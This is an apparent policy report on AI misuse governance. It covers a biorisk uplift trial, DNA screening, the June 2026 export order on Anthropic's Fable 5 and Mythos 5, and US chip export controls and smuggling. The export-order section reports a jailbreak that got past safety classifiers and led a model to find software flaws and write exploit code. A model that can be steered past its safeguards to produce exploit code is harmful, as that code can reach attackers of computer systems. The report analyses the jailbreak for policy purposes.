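The models used in the trial are now well over a year old, and AI has improved enormously since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Trained biologists may also be a greater concern than novices, since they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, including ready-made DNA fragments. A real attacker would have to obtain these, and the trial did not test whether AI helps with that.

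AI developers set their own thresholds for this risk. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The "Critical" level included enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar threshold for helping people with basic technical training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. Participants in the trial used Opus 4 and on average gained little from AI, so the precaution may have been unnecessary for novices, but it was still reasonable given how little the trial could detect.

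The chair of the treaty talks in Geneva opened the August session by raising concern about recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Screening against a list of known pathogens may miss a new design. NTI therefore wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences, which would mean updating the list regularly.

### Materials instead of chips

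A physical material may be a better chokepoint than compute for this danger. A handful of companies control the supply of advanced AI chips, but that gives a government little power over a program that runs on an old laptop, as MegaSyn did. Even AlphaFold 2 took far less compute to train than a model like GPT-4. A chip rule strict enough to prevent people from building small biological models would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary science. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order no matter what software the customer used to design it, and the check works equally well if the customer used no AI.

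Controls on compute matter more for the large general models that might guide a novice through laboratory work, because training them takes thousands of chips. Their developers can also refuse dangerous questions and monitor accounts while the models stay on company servers. Screening DNA orders adds protection if those measures fail, for example when someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

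Better software will not close some of the gaps in DNA screening. Gronvall notes that people can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and some dangerous pathogens exist in nature or in laboratory freezers. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic. For chemical weapons, the relevant suppliers are those that sell precursors, and a government that wants to guard against MegaSyn's molecules has to keep its list of controlled ingredients up to date.

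## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

A government can also cut off access to a model after it is built but before anyone misuses it. The US Commerce Department did this on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order relied on export law, which officials had until then applied to AI almost entirely through controls on chips.

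### Eighteen days

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic made it available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

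Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Anthropic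 had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". He left Fable 5 under restriction. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the order, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

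In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offers no hearing or appeal.

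### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave a fuller public account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

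Anthropic disputed this on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

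Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but others can check its claim by giving the same code to other models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the public evidence gives little reason to think this jailbreak made Fable 5 more dangerous than models the government did not restrict. Officials may have had other evidence, but they have not published it.

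### How export law came to cover a chatbot

The Export Administration Regulations cover software and technology as well as physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can privately notify a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has regularly used these "is informed" letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Before the June 2026 order, BIS had never used one to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

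Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. One allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power before. Both powers concern exports and similar transfers, so the order was lawful only if using a model counts as an export or similar transfer.

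Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) gives two definitions that matter here:

- An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States.
- A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's home country.

The second definition depends on the word "release". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), someone releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or by sharing the technology in speech or writing.

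If a French engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in her program, a server sends back an answer, but she never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

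If the engineer asks the same question from Paris, only text, not the model, crosses the border. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not yet have the power to control it.

The government could reply in two ways. The first is that access to a model might slowly transfer its technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility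 doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers one either.

Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberweapon. This seems the better argument, but it applies only to dangerous answers. To justify stopping all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

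The law applies much more easily to model weights. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights probably receives controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that banning such access could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later. Courts are usually reluctant to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so whether it was lawful may remain undecided until BIS sends another such letter.

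### Speed and precision

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the legal case for the government. It argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced AI models. The practical case is stronger. Only one company had to obey, the government knew where to find it, and because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, it had good reason to take a threat of prosecution seriously. Anthropic shut off access in less than seven hours, whereas an investigation of a single foreign hacker can take years and end without an arrest. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, the order would have taken it away from every user before anyone did serious harm. The government could also reverse a mistaken shutdown, but not a successful attack on a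 power grid.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Officials can count crates of physical goods, check serial numbers and visit warehouses. Customers of a cloud service sign up with an email address, can disguise their location with cheap software, and can forward the model's answers to anyone.

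This is a good objection to sorting users by nationality, but the developer's servers are still a chokepoint for a hosted model. Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone, though not for foreigners alone. Nationality was also a poor test for the danger Amazon had reported, because even if Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have left Fable 5 available to American criminals.

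The resulting restriction was very blunt. A total shutdown stops all misuse and legitimate use, so it scores only 1 on Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio. It does more good than harm only if the misuse was doing more damage than the legitimate use was worth. According to Anthropic's statement, Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Security staff who used the two models to find and repair flaws also lost access, including those in allied countries.

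Some users could switch to Anthropic's older models, which made the shutdown less disruptive. But hackers could switch too, and not only to Anthropic's models. The weights of China's Kimi models can be downloaded, and no American order can remove copies from computers abroad. If Kimi K2.7 could do everything in the Amazon report, the order did not keep that ability from anyone determined to have it. A shutdown makes more sense when the hosted model is well ahead of what people can download, but even then it delays misuse only by the few months that open-weight models need to catch up.

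The eventual remedy was much more precise than the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It interrupts more harmless programming work than the previous classifier did, but most users keep the service. The order may have hastened this repair, but it is not clear that the government needed to close the whole service to get it. That depends on whether Anthropic really had refused to act.

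### No standard and no review

The order's critics objected to the procedure as much as the outcome. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what standard he had applied, whether he had tested other models against it, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law on emerging technologies requires (Office of Congressman Liccardo, 2026).

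At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but "is informed" letters do not have to. Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Commerce Department's testing centre, not BIS, does such assessments.

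Without a published standard that the government applies to every developer, it is hard to tell a security decision from a political one. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. These events don't prove that the order was a punishment, and officials did have a report of a jailbreak.

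R Street argues that secrecy also gives foreign governments a reason to build their own models or buy them from other countries, since they now know that Washington can cut off American models without notice or explanation. Using this power often would therefore weaken it, because it works only on people who depend on American models.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a gentler procedure, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has three main steps:

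1. Security agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

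The same executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It therefore combines a use-based rule with an upstream control, though the upstream control covers only hacking and not, for example, biological weapons.

R Street describes the action against Fable 5 as the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. The order's text is narrower than that criticism implies. Its section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing law. Trump did not promise that the Commerce Department would not use export controls.

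In practice the two have worked together. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the executive order created a de facto licensing system. Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

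The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers outside the discussions therefore have no public text setting out what the government expects.

### Three proposals in Congress

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, and that none would override stronger state laws.

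- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, but it would have overridden new state laws on matters such as audits and incident reports, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Trahan's revised version drops this restriction on the states.
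- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could block a release simply by withholding approval. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced its introduction on 3 December (Targeted News Service).
- The SAFE AI Act would let the government stop a model in an emergency, when it poses "a serious and immediate danger", and would impose civil penalties on developers who break its safety rules. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It is still a discussion draft.

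None of the three is law, and any bill the current Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Approval before release would avoid the worst feature of the June order, because nobody would be relying on the model yet. But it would delay every advanced model, including the safe ones. It would also not help with a jailbreak discovered after approval, as happened with Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved that model before its release.

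An emergency power like the one in the SAFE AI Act would cover late discoveries, and a statute could require evidence and a right of appeal. But it is hard to decide what counts as an emergency. On Sacks's account the June jailbreak was one, and on Anthropic's it clearly was not. Anthropic suggested a more definite test in a confidential draft bill obtained by Politico. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would still have to predict the damage, but they would have to defend a specific prediction. If weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, Fable 5 added almost nothing to the expected harm and would have stayed online under this test.

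A regulator would have to act before an open-weight model is released, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Even then, an American regulator could not stop a developer in China from publishing comparable weights. The US government's main influence over that developer comes earlier, through the chips the developer needs for training.

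## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. This is the largest test so far of an upstream control on AI compute. The controls are meant to limit what a rival state's companies and armed forces can do with AI. Making misuse harder for criminals or terrorists would be a side effect.

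### The rules of 2022 to 2025

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H200 carries out about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling versions of its chips in China with slower connections but the same processing power.

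In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test, so those versions needed a licence too. It also extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS said it wanted to restrict China's ability to make high-end chips as well as to buy them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

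The 2022 rule also required licences for the equipment that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, and for Americans who help those factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the equipment rules and changed the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, which can bind a factory in Taiwan because the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

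A Chinese company could still design its own AI chip and order it from a foreign factory through a front company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) required chip factories and packaging companies to check their customers. If BIS has not approved or authorised the designer of an advanced chip, the factory must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise.

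That month the outgoing Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally repealed most of it only in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that it was unclear during those 18 months which parts still applied.

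### Licences to sell the H200 to China

Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to sell chips like the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review, subject to several conditions:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must already be on sale in the United States.
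- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

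The H200's processing performance is more than three times the threshold set by the 2022 controls. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the US government raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at about the same time as the policy revision. The government may therefore also earn money from the trade it licenses.

The rule favours Chinese companies' data centres in China over their data centres abroad. By default, BIS still refuses a licence if a company with a Chinese parent wants H200s for a data centre outside China. It might therefore approve chips for Shanghai but refuse the same company the same chips for Kuala Lumpur, where American inspectors could probably inspect them more easily.

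Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200 chips entered mainland China in the eleven months after the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow their sale. The conditions on the sales may have put buyers off, or Beijing may have wanted them to use Chinese chips.

### Renting chips abroad

For most of this period, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could lawfully rent them, because BIS did not count remote use as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The chips could stay in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, while only the customer's data and results crossed the border.

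A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen.

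Compute counts as significant above a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Without exceeding that limit, a Chinese developer could still perform the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. This assumes that training uses 16-bit numbers, as it often does, and that the chips do useful work 40% of the time. Dividing 12 million by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, and 40% of that is about 3 × 10¹⁷. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so it would be hard to get round the limit by splitting a single training run between buildings. A developer might be able to get round it by renting from several unconnected data centres for separate jobs.

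Under the rule, a data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers also needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies more than the limit. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose the five countries because he sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Diversion means moving a controlled product from its approved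 buyer or place to a forbidden one. Most of the burden falls on honest companies in those countries, which must wait for licences that local American competitors do not need.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips. From 2023 to November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them, worth at least $4.6 billion. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, and to other Chinese customers. Whether anyone broke American law depends on who controlled Megaspeed and where the chips went:

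- If Megaspeed was a genuinely Singaporean company and the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, the rentals were generally legal before November 2026.
- If its ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers needed a licence, even if the chips never left Malaysia.
- If someone moved the chips to China without a licence, that was smuggling, whoever owned Megaspeed.

Several facts cast doubt on Megaspeed's independence. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS extended its controls to Chinese companies abroad, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly created Singaporean entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience at the time and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Alibaba became its main customer. According to reports that Grunewald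 collects, Alibaba also lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and journalists who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. This evidence does not prove that Megaspeed was Chinese, but a careful seller should have asked who owned it.

The evidence of smuggling is weaker. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. Grunewald reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, instead describes the gap as a shortfall of 50,000 in the count Nvidia gave officials of chips sold through hardware partners. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment.

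Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). A missing chip may be in a building that nobody has visited. But a rental company earns nothing from chips in a warehouse, and Nvidia's explanation does not account for why so many were there.

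On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors charged a Chinese national, Shuwei Shao, with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). He allegedly placed orders through his own companies to hide the real buyers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the conspirators allegedly showed American inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and no jury has yet heard the evidence. If the allegation about replicas is true, inspectors cannot rely on counting servers in a warehouse, which strengthens the case for chips that report their own location.

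### How much compute reaches China

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably" make up almost half of China's AI compute. Remote access was mostly legal when he published the estimate on 11 November 2026, eight days before the new rule took effect, so the figure includes compute obtained through a gap in the rules as well as through violations of them. The estimate is bound to be uncertain because smugglers hide their shipments and data centres rarely publish lists of their customers.

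The United States can try to cut off access to a rented chip in Malaysia by threatening the data centre's future supplies, but a smuggled chip in China remains usable until it wears out or becomes obsolete, whatever BIS does.

Another estimate covers only physical shipments. The news site The Information, citing two people who know Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, reported that she helped to arrange for about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to be moved into China. They were worth at least $7.5 billion, or about $31,000 each, which is plausible because Megaspeed's own imports averaged about $34,000 each. It is unclear how far the two totals overlap.

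If the figure of 240,000 is right, the shipments linked to one broker contained six times as many chips as Grunewald thinks China has received under the new licences. But if each chip was about as fast as an H100, the shipments made up only 1.6% of the world total, which Epoch AI estimated at 15 million H100-equivalents. Leaks can therefore be much larger than legal sales to China and still leave Chinese developers with far less compute than American ones.

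### Other smuggling cases

The US government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, with allegations covering billions of dollars' worth of chips. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which predates the charge against Shao. The statement also says that export-control penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but this increase is hard to interpret because one or two large settlements can multiply the total.

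The case that Shao has now joined began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and others. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers involved. Grunewald points out that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Anyone who compared the orders with that capacity could have seen that something was wrong.

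Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have brought cases under local fraud law (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026)). One defendant, Li, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. He allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that his company would keep the servers it was buying and lease them out (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges and Four Companies Face Charges* (2026)). In another case, the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner in the region, has pleaded not guilty to charges connected with an alleged smuggling operation.

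According to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### Punishing sellers and smugglers

Export controls, like laws against harmful uses of AI, are enforced by punishing people. Prosecutors have to find a smuggler who sends servers to Shenzhen and prove what he knew, just as they do with a hacker. Controlling an input helps mainly because the government can threaten fewer, larger and more visible parties. Anyone with a computer can try to hack a company, but almost all the chips in these cases come from one designer, and a small number of manufacturers build them into servers.

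Such companies are much easier to deter than hackers. The law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. Suppose a company makes $4.6 billion of illegal sales, half of which is profit. It gains $2.3 billion and risks a penalty of $9.2 billion, so by Becker's formula it is deterred if the chance of paying the full penalty is above 2.3 ÷ 9.2, or 25%. Nvidia could pay a $9.2 billion fine, but Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023.

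The smuggling cases are also larger. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, the 17 defendants average more than $100 million each, while the average cybercrime complaint to the FBI in 2025 was for about $20,700. A successful smuggling investigation can therefore stop far more harm than a typical hacking investigation, even if it takes years.

The Megaspeed case shows how much of this advantage disappears further down the supply chain. BIS began investigating the company in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed directly. American and Singaporean officials visited the company that month and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025.

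McGuire suggests that the later chips may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but companies can sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. To be effective, the controls have to bind resellers as well as the one company that designs the chips. The number of possible resellers is unlimited, since the owner of a shell company that BIS blacklists can register another.

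The government also relies on sellers to investigate their customers, although the sellers profit from every sale. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, said he had not known that Megaspeed was diverting chips and could not be held accountable for his customers' sales. McGuire sees "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and takes it as a warning against outsourcing enforcement to companies. Nvidia's board is investigating Jensen Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whose company Nvidia was responsible for checking.

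The US government shared responsibility for the failure with Nvidia. In November 2025, Nvidia said it had asked officials whether it had to stop supplying Megaspeed, and they had said no. BIS could have sent suppliers an "is informed" letter, the instrument it later used against Anthropic. Megaspeed was still receiving some of the world's best chips more than a year after BIS opened its investigation. Officials may have wanted stronger evidence before acting, or they may have wanted to avoid alerting the suspects.

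That record is a better guide to BIS's enforcement capacity than the number of people charged. The agency's workload has also grown. It expected the January rule alone to add about 100 licence applications a year, and it must now consider shipments to five more countries and check the customers of data centres worldwide. BIS can pass some of this work to exporters, but the Megaspeed case suggests that someone must then check the exporters.

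Foreign governments can give only limited help, because police in a country that servers pass through can prove very little without records from the American seller and from the country where the servers went next. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that the Singaporean police found insufficient evidence of offences by Huang and cited the limited information they had received. They had asked for information about Super Micro in 2025 and got little. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. Singapore's home affairs minister had warned in March 2025 that the country has "no visibility beyond our borders" (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*).

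### The cost to Chinese developers

If Grunewald is right and the United States stopped all smuggling and rental, Chinese developers would have only slightly more than half of their present compute. That would be a serious loss, and it means the controls could still do much more than they have so far. But the estimate doesn't cover how much compute China would have if the controls had never existed, so it isn't enough to judge their effect to date.

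Lack of compute is a plausible reason why China's open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but American developers also have more money and a head start. Some Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, which may shorten the delay. A gap of a few months is therefore weak evidence for or against the controls.

The controls do raise Chinese companies' costs and make their access to compute less certain. The companies have to work through intermediaries, who presumably charge for the risk, and those that rent servers abroad can lose them when the rules change. The rental rule will provide a better test of whether limited compute holds Chinese developers back. If large amounts of rented compute disappear in February 2027 and Chinese developers then fall further behind, the lack of compute will look like the cause. If they keep pace, they may have found other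 chips or become better at using the ones they have.

### Chinese chip factories

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. The controls do add to the incentive, but Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022. Since then Chinese companies have reportedly begun mass-producing immersion lithography machines, and they have gained ground in memory chips.

None of this shows that Chinese factories can replace Nvidia. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is still much smaller than TSMC and cannot buy EUV machines. The smuggling cases also suggest that Chinese AI chips are worse, more expensive or scarcer than Nvidia's, because otherwise hardly anyone would risk prison to import Nvidia's or pay for servers in Malaysia.

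Chinese designers have also tried to use foreign factories. McGuire says the US government had not fully enforced the earlier rules meant to stop Chinese shell companies from making AI chips at TSMC and Samsung. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways a factory can show that an unapproved designer's chip is harmless. The rule should be easier to enforce than a ban on renting, because very few factories can make the chips.

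Selling chips to China and selling it the machines that make them have opposite effects on China's chip industry. A Chinese developer that can buy H200s has less reason to buy from a domestic supplier that is still learning, whereas access to foreign lithography machines lets a Chinese factory supply that developer sooner. The least effective combination for Washington would therefore be to refuse the chips and allow the machines.

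Two bills in Congress would tighten the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would write the restrictions on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, into law for at least 18 months, so that the president could not relax them by regulation. The MATCH Act would strengthen the equipment controls and ban exports of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. McGuire expects Congress to pass both bills by the end of 2026, but neither was law in early December.

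The effect of the MATCH Act would depend on how good China's own immersion machines are. Losing access to ASML's would hold Chinese factories back for years if the domestic machines are slow or unreliable, but if they work well, the ban would come too late to do much except give Chinese toolmakers a protected market. The many machines ASML has already delivered to China would keep printing chips for as long as the factories could maintain them.

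### Misuse by anyone else

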